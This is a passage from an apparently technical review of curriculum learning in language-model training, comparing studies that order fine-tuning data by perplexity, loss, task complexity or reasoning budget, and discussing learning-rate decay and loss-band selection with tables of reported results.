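| Difficulty of understanding the problem | 3 of 15 |

Even for one model and one dataset, training on easy problems first can be better or worse depending on how "easy" is defined. The clearest example is Llama, which scored an average of 4.0 points higher when training started with low-perplexity problems rather than high-perplexity ones. But it also scored an average of 4.3 points higher when training started with the problems that had the most reasoning steps rather than the fewest, and this order raised its GSM8K score to 70.9 percent from a baseline of 62.5.

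The paper calls an order "forward" when the score rises, which for pass rate puts the hardest problems first. The table above corrects for this. Mistral's five scores for that order are identical to its five scores for a different order elsewhere in the paper, which suggests a copying error. Without Mistral, the count for pass rate is 5 of 10. Another table lists 58.20 percent for Llama on MATH, where its baseline is 18.55 percent. Llama's MetaMathQA score is also 58.20 percent.

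Jia and colleagues also trained Llama on one tier of token-level perplexity at a time and compared it with a model trained on a random third of the data. The medium tier gave most of the improvement. Easier tests benefited more from the low-to-medium range, and harder tests from the medium-to-high range. With token-level entropy, however, the high tier worked better on the easier tests and the low tier on the harder ones. Since the two scores should be nearly equivalent, the results are weak evidence for any particular tier. The researchers present them in a bar chart, without exact numbers.

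The paper also tests weighting individual tokens by the model's current uncertainty instead of reordering the problems. All 36 accuracies from this method are below the shuffled baselines of the main experiment. The paper gives no unweighted baseline for this setup, so the weighting may not be the cause of the lower accuracies.

### An instruction-tuned model and a measure of usefulness

Jiang and colleagues argue that a curriculum based only on difficulty starts with examples that a pretrained model has already mastered and ends with a mixture of informative examples and noise. Their alternative, Difficulty-Utility Curriculum Learning (DUCL), also estimates how much each example would help.

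The paper compared this ordering with shuffling and forward perplexity order. The experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, on the mathematics part of OpenThoughts, whose solutions come from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The paper doesn't specify which model computed the perplexities, and there was no run in reverse order.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Shuffled | Forward perplexity | DUCL |
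|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.4 | 54.6 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| MMLU | 69.8 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| ARC (science questions) | 87.5 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| Average | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.8 | 55.2 |

Forward perplexity order had the lowest average, a point below shuffling. The AIME scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per year. If so, the forward-order model answered one fewer question correctly than the shuffled model in 2024 and two fewer in 2025. Those three correct answers would have raised its average above the shuffled model's.

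The forward-order model retained more of its general skills than the shuffled model, scoring higher on all four general tests, with the largest gap, 3.8 points, on IFEval. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a gradual increase in difficulty, which spares the model an abrupt change in the kind of text it sees. The model may also have retained more simply because it changed less, since it gained less in mathematics too. DUCL had the best mathematics scores and kept about as much general skill as forward perplexity order, so retention does not have to come at the expense of learning.

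Results were mixed when the researchers continued pretraining an eight-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training in forward perplexity order ended with a slightly higher validation loss than shuffling, 1.4302 compared with 1.4267, and had a higher average loss over the whole run. But it did slightly better on all three mathematics tests, averaging 32.3 percent compared with 31.7 percent for shuffling. DUCL averaged 33.6 percent. Forward order also avoided the two sudden jumps in loss that occurred with shuffling during the first 2,500 steps.

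#### How DUCL scores an example

DUCL first turns each text into a vector with a small embedding model, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. One cloud of vectors, μ, stands for what the model already knows, and another, ν, stands for the target task. The Wasserstein distance W between two clouds is based on the least movement needed to turn one into the other. Writing μ + x for μ after a small shift towards example x, the definitions are

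difficulty D(x) = W(μ + x, μ)

utility U(x) = W(μ, ν) − W(μ + x, ν)

score = D(x) / U(x)

DUCL divides each example's difficulty by its utility and trains on the examples with the lowest ratios first. Difficulty is how far learning the example would move the model's knowledge, and utility is how much closer to the target this would bring it. Suppose one example moves the model's knowledge by 1 unit and brings it 0.1 closer to the target, while another moves it by 3 units and brings it 1.5 closer. Ranking by difficulty alone puts the first example earlier, but the ratios are 10 and 2, so DUCL puts the second one earlier.

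Jiang and colleagues still use the model's loss when its original training data is unavailable. They build μ from a substitute collection and weight each text by e^(−loss), so that texts the model predicts well count more as things it has learned. To save computation, they also estimate all the ratios at once instead of recomputing the distances for every example. This shortcut takes absolute values, so an example that would move the model away from the target can look as useful as one that moves it closer.

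DUCL also uses an expanding window instead of strict sorting, but never draws an example twice. To test its difficulty score separately, the researchers slowed the window until the order became strict. Early in continued pretraining, this version had a validation loss of 1.474, compared with 1.489 for shuffling and 1.506 for strict perplexity order. The best window lowered the loss to 1.463, so most of DUCL's advantage over strict perplexity order came from its score. The researchers did not combine perplexity with an expanding window, so it is unclear how much a gentler schedule would have helped perplexity.

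Scoring the 20-billion-token collection by perplexity took about 576 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for DUCL. Jiang and colleagues describe the time for perplexity scoring as comparable to the training time and impractical for big datasets. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and scoring one with 100 million tokens would take about 3 GPU-hours at the same rate.

### A reasoning model trained in reverse order

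Li, Zhan and colleagues found by far the largest effect of data order. They were building SU-01, a model for olympiad problems in mathematics and physics, from P1-30B-A3B, which had already been through post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). P1 could solve many problems with checkable answers, but its solutions often lacked the structure of a rigorous proof. They wanted supervised fine-tuning to change how P1 reasoned without damaging its existing abilities.

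Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, generated the reference responses, which included worked solutions, checks of those solutions and corrected versions. The researchers sorted these responses by P1's perplexity, so this experiment does use per-example loss.

The researchers compared three orders on AnswerBench and AMO-Bench, two sets of competition problems with checkable answers. The truncation rate is the share of responses that reach the length limit before the model finishes.

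| Order | AnswerBench | AMO-Bench | Truncation on AnswerBench | Truncation on AMO-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 55.8 | 40.0 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Random | 39.5 | 31.0 | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| Forward | 24.3 | 15.0 | Not stated | Not stated |

The 31.5-point gap between reverse and forward order on AnswerBench is much too large to result from the choice of test problems. Truncation explains at most part of it. Even if every truncated answer in the random-order run had been correct, that run would have scored only 46.8.

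Fine-tuning at first made the model worse, and how much of its earlier ability it recovered depended on the order of the data. Random order left it well below P1's original score. Li, Zhan and colleagues suggest that reverse order works because each pass starts with the responses least like the model's own behavior, which forces it to adapt, and ends with more familiar ones, which consolidates the change. They associate high truncation with insufficient adaptation, in which the model repeats itself, keeps returning to simple ideas and continues without making progress.

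This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment tested only the order of the data. The validation runs also used different data from the final SU-01 mixture. SU-01 later reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems, but it did so after reinforcement learning and with extra computation at test time, so that result does not show how much the order contributed.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

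The studies differ in several ways at once, and no one has yet varied these factors separately.

| | Jia and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Li, Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned | Post-trained for reasoning |
| Text used for perplexity | Model's own answers | Training examples | Reference responses |
| Forward compared with shuffled | About 2 points higher for two models, equal for one | 1 point lower | 15 points lower on AnswerBench |
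| Reverse compared with shuffled | Lower for two models, higher for one | Not tested | 16 points higher on AnswerBench |

#### The starting model

A pretrained model still has to learn to answer questions, and starting with predictable examples might help. A post-trained model already does this and may gain little from examples it can easily predict. The three studies roughly fit this idea, since forward order beat shuffling on average only with pretrained models.

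In *Strategic Data Ordering*, Kim and Lee (2024) fine-tuned pretrained versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on three instruction datasets. They shuffled the data in the first epoch and then sorted it from low to high loss on the answer. Compared with shuffling throughout, sorting by loss gave a higher average in only 2 of 12 comparisons. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K in all 12, by 4.9 points on average. Sorting began after an epoch of instruction tuning, so this is not a clean test of starting from a pretrained model. Still, the consistent drop on GSM8K is evidence against a general benefit of low-to-high loss order for models of this kind.

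A better test would be to train the pretrained and post-trained versions of one model on the same data in all three orders. Until someone does this, the role of the starting model remains a hypothesis.

#### Mismatch with the teacher

In the SU-01 experiment, high perplexity may mostly indicate that DeepSeek's proof-writing style differed from P1's. Training in reverse order would then move from unfamiliar to familiar styles, not from hard to easy problems. This fits Ren, Wu and Liu's finding that models learn better from responses in familiar wording. It might also explain why Jia and colleagues found much smaller effects, because a score computed from a model's own answers does not measure how unfamiliar the teacher's style is.

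Teacher mismatch alone cannot explain all the results, because the Qwen model in the DUCL experiment also learned from another model's solutions, and forward order did it no clear harm. SU-01's data also mixed mathematics with science, programming and general instructions, so sorting by perplexity could have separated these subjects. Teacher mismatch is therefore an untested hypothesis too. Researchers could test it by keeping the problems fixed, having different models write the solutions, and sorting within each subject.

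#### What the model sees last

The final examples may affect the model more than earlier ones because later training can overwrite earlier learning. Forward order ends with the highest-loss examples, which can include wrong answers, noise and unfamiliar styles. Reverse order ends with text the model predicts well, which might help restore abilities it lost earlier in the pass.

In the DUCL experiment, the model trained in forward order kept more general skill than the shuffled one, even though it finished on high-perplexity solutions. Jia and colleagues selected the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) with the lowest validation loss, which was not necessarily the last one. This could have reduced the influence of the final examples, and the checkpoints they compared may have come after different amounts of training, although every run had the same budget.

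Pretraining experiments show that the end of training isn't always the best place for valuable data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) evaluates a finished model on its training batches in their original order. When the learning rate falls in sudden steps, the loss on those batches can be lowest well before the end. The researchers then trained new models, placing the same high-quality data in a different tenth of each run. Validation loss was lowest when they put the data where the re-evaluated batches had the lowest loss. No one has run a comparable test in fine-tuning with examples sorted by loss. A simple way to do so would be to add the same shuffled final stage to a forward and a reverse run and check whether the difference between them disappears.

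### Learning-rate decay

The learning rate usually falls during training, so the order of the data also determines how strongly each example affects the model. A lower rate reduces the effect of random noise, but also how much the model learns from good data.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested data ordering with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted from low to high quality using a separate classifier's ratings. With a constant learning rate, this order gave a much lower validation loss than shuffling. Standard decay schedules removed most of that advantage, and a longer decay or a final learning rate closer to zero reduced it further.

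They also tried replacing learning rate decay with an average of the last six checkpoints, which reduces noise while keeping the rate high. The table shows the average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Shuffled | Low to high quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually along a cosine curve | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

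Ordering by quality helped most with a constant learning rate, but that run scored only 0.39 points higher than the best shuffled run. Luo and colleagues got a larger improvement by combining quality ordering, checkpoint averaging and a milder decay, which scored 1.64 points higher than shuffling with standard decay. The best final learning rate was about a third of the peak for sorted data, but close to zero for shuffled data. A comparison that uses settings tuned for shuffled data can therefore underestimate the benefit of a curriculum.

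Later work supports the general point. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that combined general web text with a smaller amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout the run, mixing the mathematics in early gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but with a constant rate, saving it for the end was better. In all 19 comparisons of when to begin the decay, it worked best to keep the rate high for a while after introducing the mathematics, then reduce it over the last 10 to 40 percent of the remaining steps.

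The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes the same interaction in small language models. Adding more curated data in the last tenth of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until then. With gradual cosine decay, the same change gave a slightly lower score than leaving the data unchanged. *Puro-2B* (2026) follows the approach of Luo and colleagues, sorting the data within each source, continuing at a constant learning rate and averaging six late checkpoints.

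All of these experiments concern pretraining or the stage just after it, and they position data by quality or subject. Applying their results to loss order requires an assumption about what high-loss examples contain. Sorting from low to high loss puts these examples last, when the learning rate has decayed. That wastes them if they are the examples the model could learn the most from, but limits the harm they do if many are noisy or wrong.

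Fine-tuning also usually makes several passes over the data, which weakens the effect. A rough way to estimate this is to add up the learning rate over all steps and find the share that goes to the first half of the sorted data. The table assumes that the learning rate rises steadily for the first 10 percent of training and then follows a cosine decay.

| Training run | First half of the sorted data | Second half |
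|---|---|---|
| One pass, decay to zero | 78% | 22% |
| Three passes, decay to zero | 53% | 47% |
| Four passes, decay to a tenth of the peak | 51% | 49% |

The three-pass case matches the settings of Jia and colleagues, and the four-pass case matches the final training of SU-01. In both cases, the two halves of the data receive almost equal total weight. If Li, Zhan and colleagues used the same settings for their validation runs as for the final run, unequal weighting can hardly explain a gap of more than 30 points. This calculation does not account for the possibility that later steps may overwrite earlier ones, so decay could still matter by affecting the last pass.

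Learning-rate decay is a more plausible explanation for results from a single pass, such as those from Jiang and colleagues' continued pretraining. There, a standard schedule would give the high-perplexity half of a forward order only about a fifth of the learning rate summed over all steps. None of the three teams compared learning-rate schedules, and no one has tested whether a constant rate would change the ranking of forward, shuffled and reverse loss order in supervised fine-tuning.

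## Experiments that order data by task complexity

When training on examples from lowest to highest loss doesn't beat shuffling, the cause may be the loss ranking or the easy-to-hard order itself. Ordering data by known task complexity helps to separate the two. If a program generates every problem with a set number of reasoning steps, ranking the problems by step count involves no estimation error. If training in that order doesn't beat shuffling either, the failure of a loss curriculum on similar data is weak evidence against loss as a measure of difficulty. If it does beat shuffling where loss order fails, the loss ranking is more likely to be the problem.

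Jung and Jung (2025), in *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, expect task complexity to be a better basis for a curriculum than loss. They propose scoring each example by the number of steps in a stronger model's worked solution. They argue that using loss is circular, because the model's current weaknesses determine what it trains on next, and that loss does not separate those weaknesses from the complexity of the task. They predict that ordering examples by steps will work better than ordering them by length or by a judge's ratings, but they report no experiments.

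### Synthetic arithmetic and logic problems

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, generated three kinds of problem whose complexity they could set exactly:

- In chain problems, each person's quantity depends on the previous person's, and complexity is the number of inference steps. In one two-step problem, Joshua owns 15 meters of rope, receives 14 more and then has 5 meters more than Alex, so Alex has 24.
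- In addition problems, the model totals what several people own. Complexity is the number of quantities.
- In knights-and-knaves puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model works out who is who from their statements. Complexity is the number of characters.

The chain problems should suit a curriculum especially well. Removing the last person from a five-step problem leaves a four-step problem, so a model that can solve the shorter one needs only one more step to solve the longer one.

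The researchers trained on the simpler problems and tested on harder ones as well. For chains, they trained on one to five steps and tested on up to 18. They used six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and others used reinforcement learning. They compared five schedules with the same number of training updates. One drew problems at random from all levels, and two went through the levels one at a time, from easiest to hardest or the reverse. The other two used an expanding window that started from either the easiest or the hardest level.

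No schedule consistently beat random order with either training method. The paper shows the fine-tuning results only in charts, but it gives exact figures for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows accuracy on the most complex test problems, all well beyond the training range.

| Model | Test problems | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
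| Llama 3.2 1B | Chains of 11 to 18 steps | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chains of 11 to 18 steps | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Chains of 11 to 18 steps | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Chains of 11 to 18 steps | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sums of 16 to 19 numbers | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sums of 16 to 19 numbers | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Sums of 16 to 19 numbers | 51% | 59% | 58% |

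Training raised accuracy by as much as 77 points, but accuracy under the two orders never differed by more than 2 points. Each figure comes from 512 or 1,024 problems, so gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

Chains with more steps were harder for Llama 3.2 1B. Before training, it solved 95 percent of one-step chains, 39 percent of five-step chains and 3 percent of those with 11 or more steps. Ordering by complexity therefore ran from easy to hard for this model, but it still made no difference, so a mismatch between complexity and difficulty does not explain the lack of effect. The result for Qwen3 1.7B is less informative because that model already solved at least 97 percent of the chains at every training level, so the chains hardly differed in difficulty.

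The evidence is weaker for supervised fine-tuning, which is where developers would use a loss curriculum. On the addition problems and logic puzzles, fine-tuning sometimes left accuracy on the harder test problems lower than it was before training. Mordig and colleagues suspect that the models memorized patterns in the training solutions. If a training method teaches little that carries over to harder problems, putting the examples in a better order can't help much.

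The schedules also differed in their mix of problems. Each run repeated its last phase, so going up one level at a time devoted a third of the chain training to five-step problems, compared with a fifth under random order. The upward-expanding window devoted about 41 percent to one-step problems and 7 percent to five-step ones. Since accuracy barely changed, neither the order nor the mix seems to have mattered much, unless their effects cancelled out. Prompt length grew in proportion to complexity, so the experiment also tested ordering by length. It compared only final accuracy and did not measure whether a curriculum sped up learning.

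These results make it plausible that loss curricula have small effects on similar problems because they put the examples in an unhelpful order. The results can't explain the large effect that Li, Zhan and colleagues found when ordering by perplexity, which may have sorted their data by something other than the number of steps.

### Cases where easy-to-hard order helped

Ordering data by known or estimated complexity did help in other experiments, such as the Sudoku runs discussed earlier, but the Sudoku study found no advantage on iGSM.

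Liu, Magelinski and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders of Thought*, found one in supervised fine-tuning. They had a language model make GSM8K problems easier by replacing some of the given facts with the conclusion that follows from them. A three-step problem becomes a two-step problem, then a one-step problem, then one that contains its own answer. The difficulty score is the model's estimate of the fewest steps needed to solve the problem.

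On average across several mathematics tests, training on problems with few steps before those with many beat random order, and the reverse order did worst. An adaptive schedule, which favored the levels where validation accuracy was improving most, did best. But on held-out GSM8K problems, random order was among the best schedules and beat the fixed easy-to-hard order. The benefit therefore seems to come from better transfer to other kinds of problems. The paper shows these comparisons only as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

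Reinforcement learning gives a stronger reason to start with easy problems, because a model that fails every attempt at a problem gets no reward to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Blocksworld, a task that involves planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model solved nothing at any of the four difficulty levels after training on only the hardest, but training on all four enabled it to solve some of the hardest problems.

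The experiments also included Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Complexity is the plan length in Blocksworld and the number of operations in Countdown. The gradual schedules in the table always mix neighboring complexity levels and move the center of the mixture towards harder problems.

| Schedule | Hardest Blocksworld level | Hardest Countdown level |
|---|---|---|
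| Random mixture | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| Gradual, fast with a broad mixture | 32.9% | 18.9% |
| Gradual, intermediate | 10.5% | 41.0% |
| Gradual, slow with a narrow mixture | 2.0% | 17.1% |

Training on one level at a time was much worse than random order on Blocksworld but much better on Countdown. The best gradual schedule for each task beat both of these approaches, but no single gradual schedule did so on both tasks. Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three settings in their main comparison, which favors their method.

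This benefit may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning. A reference response gives the model a target for every token, even on a problem the model could never solve by itself, so the model can learn from hard examples from the start.

### An early test with instructions

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Instruct*, tested ordering data by complexity on general instructions. They asked GPT-4 to represent each of 1,000 Alpaca instructions as a tree of its main concepts, add 3, 6 or 10 nouns or verbs as new nodes, and turn the tree back into a sentence. With ten extra nodes, a request for strategies to reduce air pollution also covered emissions at different altitudes, factories, vehicles, monitoring equipment and enforcement. Complexity here means the amount of detail in a request, not the number of reasoning steps.

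GPT-4 also wrote the responses. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on each version and had GPT-4 compare each fine-tuned model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Three runs used all the complexity levels, and the ordered curricula among them spent a third of their training steps on each level.

| Training data | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
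| Original instructions | 46.02% |
| 3 added nodes | 59.53% |
| 6 added nodes | 66.38% |
| 10 added nodes | 72.66% |
| All three levels, mixed | 62.59% |
| All three levels, hard to easy | 65.05% |
| All three levels, easy to hard | 70.95% |

Training in easy-to-hard order clearly beat mixing the complexity levels, but it did slightly worse than training on the most complex instructions alone, a difference within sampling error. Zhao and colleagues conclude that large models can learn directly from complex examples and have little need to see simple ones first.

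The data the model saw last may also have affected the results. The easy-to-hard run ended on the data that gave the best results when used alone, and the hard-to-easy run ended on the data that gave the worst. But this doesn't explain why the mixed run did worst of the three, and the paper gives only one result per order.

The more complex examples were also longer, with about 609,000 tokens in the ten-node set compared with 186,000 in the original. Length did not fully explain the results, because training on 4,000 original instructions with 757,000 tokens gave a win rate of only 55.85 percent.

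### Random order with a growing dataset

Training on an expanding window of examples could improve results just because the dataset grows, however the examples are ranked. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) tested this in image classification in *When Do Curricula Work?* by adding examples in random order at the same pace as in the ranked curricula. They combined 180 pacing functions with easy-first, hard-first and random orders, and ran each combination three times on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

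Their difficulty score reflects how consistently trained networks classify an image correctly when it was left out of the training data, not task complexity. On CIFAR-10, its rank correlation with a network's loss was 0.84 after 10 epochs but only 0.09 after 200, probably because the network had memorized its training images by then. The experiment is therefore a control for the order, using a score that behaves much like early training loss.

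The best of 180 schedules can appear to improve training by luck alone. Even if all the schedules were equally good, the expected value of the best three-run average would exceed the true mean by about 1.6 times the standard deviation of a single run. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur allowed for this by running ordinary training 540 times, dividing the runs into 180 groups of three and using the best group as their baseline. None of the three orders significantly improved on that baseline. On CIFAR-10, the best average came from a random order.

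Easy-first order helped when training was very short. It gave no benefit with 17,600 steps, some with 1,760 steps (about five passes over the data), and more with 352 steps (about one pass). Hard-first order did not help. In the shortest runs, even random order with a growing dataset beat ordinary training, so part of the easy-first gain came from adding examples gradually.

Easy-first order also performed best by a wide margin when the researchers randomly permuted 20 to 80 percent of the labels. With 20 and 60 percent noise, the best schedules effectively left out the mislabeled images. These schedules filtered the data more than they ordered it, and a developer could get the same effect by removing those images and shuffling the rest.

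Supervised fine-tuning also makes few passes over imperfect data, but these networks started from scratch, so the benefit in short training runs may not transfer to pretrained models.

### Complexity measured by reasoning budget

A task's exact complexity may not match how hard it is for a model. Computer scientists classify problems by how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the input. Sorting a list is easy by this standard, while subset sum, the task of finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, is hard. Yet in *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that a 253-billion-parameter Nemotron model needed more tokens to reach 50 percent accuracy on sorting than on subset sum when each list had 80 numbers. They suggest that a sorted list offers many chances for error, while a model can often find a suitable subset without checking every one.

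Their alternative measure starts with a long reasoning trace of up to 16,000 tokens. They cut it off at various points from 1,000 tokens upwards and ask the model for an answer each time. They then plot accuracy against the logarithm of the token budget and define

LLM Complexity = 1 − (area under the accuracy curve ÷ width of the budget range)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0, 20, 60, 80 and 80 percent at budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The average accuracies over the four intervals are 10, 40, 70 and 80 percent. The budgets are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the normalized area is the mean of these averages, 0.5. The complexity is one minus the area, which is also 0.5. A task on which the model reaches 80 percent at every budget has a complexity of 0.2.

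This score depends on models' answers, so unlike a count of steps, it is not intrinsic, but it can be independent of the model being trained if another model supplies the answers. On 12 algorithmic tasks, the rankings from five large models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.834. Counting the tokens in each model's reasoning gave 0.836, so the score was no more consistent across models than token counts were. It was more stable when the researchers changed the prompt, with an average correlation of 0.913 compared with 0.875 for token counts. On 200 mathematics problems, the score barely correlated with labels meant to approximate difficulty for people.

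The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the Nemotron model's solutions to ten of the tasks and held out the other two. Four curricula applied the same formula to different scores. The formula favors low-scoring examples at first and weights examples more evenly over time. The table gives the average accuracy and spread over three random seeds.

| Training order | Ten training tasks | Two new tasks |
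|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.75 ± 0.00% | 46.25 ± 0.00% |
| Random | 41.75 ± 2.63% | 41.67 ± 1.44% |
| Program running time | 38.92 ± 0.80% | 41.25 ± 2.17% |
| Length of the reference solution | 44.17 ± 1.01% | 45.42 ± 4.02% |
| Tokens needed to approach peak accuracy | 43.33 ± 0.52% | 43.75 ± 3.31% |
| LLM Complexity | 44.42 ± 0.76% | 48.33 ± 5.05% |

LLM Complexity had the highest average on both sets, but with only three runs per order, its lead over random order could be due to chance. The lead is 2.7 points on the training tasks and 6.7 points on the new ones, with standard errors of 1.6 and 3.0 if the spreads are standard deviations. The paper's evaluation settings also imply only 40 test problems per task, so the lead on the two new tasks is about five problems out of 80. On the training tasks, sorting by solution length did almost as well.

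The curriculum also changed how often each example appeared in training. At the start, an example with a complexity of 0.2 was roughly 50 times as likely to be chosen as one with a complexity of 0.8, and at the end it was still 2.7 times as likely. Easy examples therefore made up more of the training data than under random order. A fairer control would use the same overall mix of examples in shuffled order.

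The poor result for program running time is clearer, since it scored 5.5 points below LLM Complexity on the training tasks, well beyond the variation between seeds. An objective measure of the work a task requires can evidently be a bad basis for a curriculum, although the different scores also produced different mixes of data.

Neither Wu, Yuan and colleagues nor Mordig and colleagues tested loss as a difficulty score. Jia and colleagues compared step count with perplexity, but not with loss on the reference responses. For a cleaner test, researchers could train copies of one model on the same synthetic problems, ordered by step count, by loss on the reference solutions, and in several random orders. Where step count and loss ranked problems differently, the model's pass rate before training would help show which better matched the problems' difficulty for that model.

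## Experiments that train on one range of loss

Another way to test loss as a signal is to divide a dataset by loss and train a separate copy of the model on each part. Every copy trains on the same number of examples in shuffled order, so the results show which examples are useful. They don't show which examples should come first, because no copy trains on more than one part.

Some researchers who select data by difficulty recommend hard examples, others easy ones, and others those in between. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this disagreement comes from differences in the amount of training data.

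### The best loss band depends on the amount of data

Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with its parameters frozen, to compute the average loss on worked solutions from OpenMath, a collection of mathematics problems. They divided the solutions into seven loss bands, from 0.4–0.6 up to 1.8–2.2. They drew 128,000 examples from each band and trained on subsets that doubled in size from 1,000 to 128,000. Each run made one pass over its data. The test score was the average accuracy on the MATH500, AIME 2024 and Minerva Math problem sets.

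The 0.6–0.8 loss band gave the best results with little data, but the best band rose to 1.2–1.4 with more data. These bands correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 3.3–4.1. Neither the lowest nor the highest band was best. The paper shows these results in a chart, without exact figures.

Two other measures gave a similar pattern: the length of the worked solution, and how often a 72-billion-parameter model failed the problem in 32 attempts. For failure rate, the best range moved from below 25 percent to 25–50 percent. Failure rate does not depend on how the reference response is worded, so familiar wording alone probably doesn't explain the shift. The pattern for length also appeared with a Llama model and with science questions.

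The number of training steps is a possible confounder, because hard examples might need more updates. With 64 examples per step, a run on 1,000 examples updates the model about 16 times, compared with 2,000 times for a run on 128,000. Liu and colleagues say that the training loss had converged in all their experiments, which counts against this explanation, but repeating the small datasets for more steps would test it directly. They report gains relative to the model before fine-tuning, so the band results do not show whether the best band beats a random sample of the same size.

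Two smaller studies also support training on the middle of the range, with qualifications. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found that solutions with a perplexity of 2 to 3 were better training data than those with a perplexity of 1 to 2, while very high perplexities made learning difficult. A perplexity of 2 to 3 corresponds to a loss of 0.69 to 1.10, which is between the two best bands in the OpenMath experiment.

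Zhang and Gross (2026), in *PPL-Factory*, seem to find the opposite shift. The easiest examples worked best when they kept a large share of a dataset, and a random sample from a wide middle band worked best when they kept less than 30 percent. But keeping the easiest 70 percent of a dataset mainly removes the hardest examples and leaves much of the middle. GSM8K, one of their datasets, has only about 7,500 training problems, so even the whole set is small by the standards of the OpenMath experiment.

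Zhang and Gross's results give little support to choosing a middle band by ordinary loss. Across three Llama models, two mathematics tests and three dataset sizes, training on the examples closest to the median perplexity beat training on a random sample in only 5 of 18 comparisons. The full PPL-Factory method scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, then samples at random from the middle. It beat random selection in 17 of 18 comparisons, often by less than a point. When they replaced its score with the loss on the whole response, GSM8K accuracy was 36.5, 36.4 and 35.3 percent at the three sizes, compared with 36.6, 36.2 and 35.9 percent for random selection.

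### Generalization and extrapolation

To explain the shifting optimum, Liu and colleagues used iGSM, the synthetic word problems in which a program sets the number of operations. They first trained the Qwen model on problems with 2 to 8 operations to familiarize it with the format. They then fine-tuned copies, each on problems with a single number of operations, and tested them on problems with 2 to 20.

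Training on easy problems raised accuracy on easy test problems but lowered it on harder ones. Training on very hard problems with too little data lowered accuracy at every difficulty level, including that of the training problems. As the hard dataset grew, training on it began to raise accuracy on hard test problems, while more easy data helped little.

Liu and colleagues explain this with two gaps. The generalization gap is how much worse a model does on new examples of the kind it trained on than on the training examples themselves. The extrapolation gap is the further loss in performance when the test problems are of a different kind. They adapt a standard result from learning theory to bound both:

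expected test loss ≤ training loss + C · √((KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)) + C · TV

Here n is the number of training examples, and C is an upper limit on the loss of any example. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of model parameters after and before fine-tuning, and measures how far fine-tuning moves the model. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the training data differs from the test data on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

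The square-root term bounds the generalization gap and shrinks as n grows. The TV term bounds the extrapolation gap and does not depend on n. In the hypothetical example below, the hard data is closer to the test problems but requires a larger change to the model. The last two columns give √(KL/2n) + TV, with C = 1 and the smaller terms omitted.

| Training data | KL | TV | Total with 5,000 examples | Total with 50,000 examples |
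|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

Easy data has the lower total with 5,000 examples, and hard data has the lower total with 50,000. A stronger starting model may need to change less to learn the hard data, which would lower the KL and make hard data worthwhile with fewer examples. This matches another iGSM result, in which the best difficulty was higher for a model first trained on problems with up to eight operations than for one first trained on problems with up to six.

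Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not prove that harder data requires a larger change to the model. It is also only an upper bound, so one dataset can have a lower bound than another without giving a lower test loss. The iGSM results are better evidence for the two gaps than the bound, because they show separately how accuracy changed on easy and hard problems.

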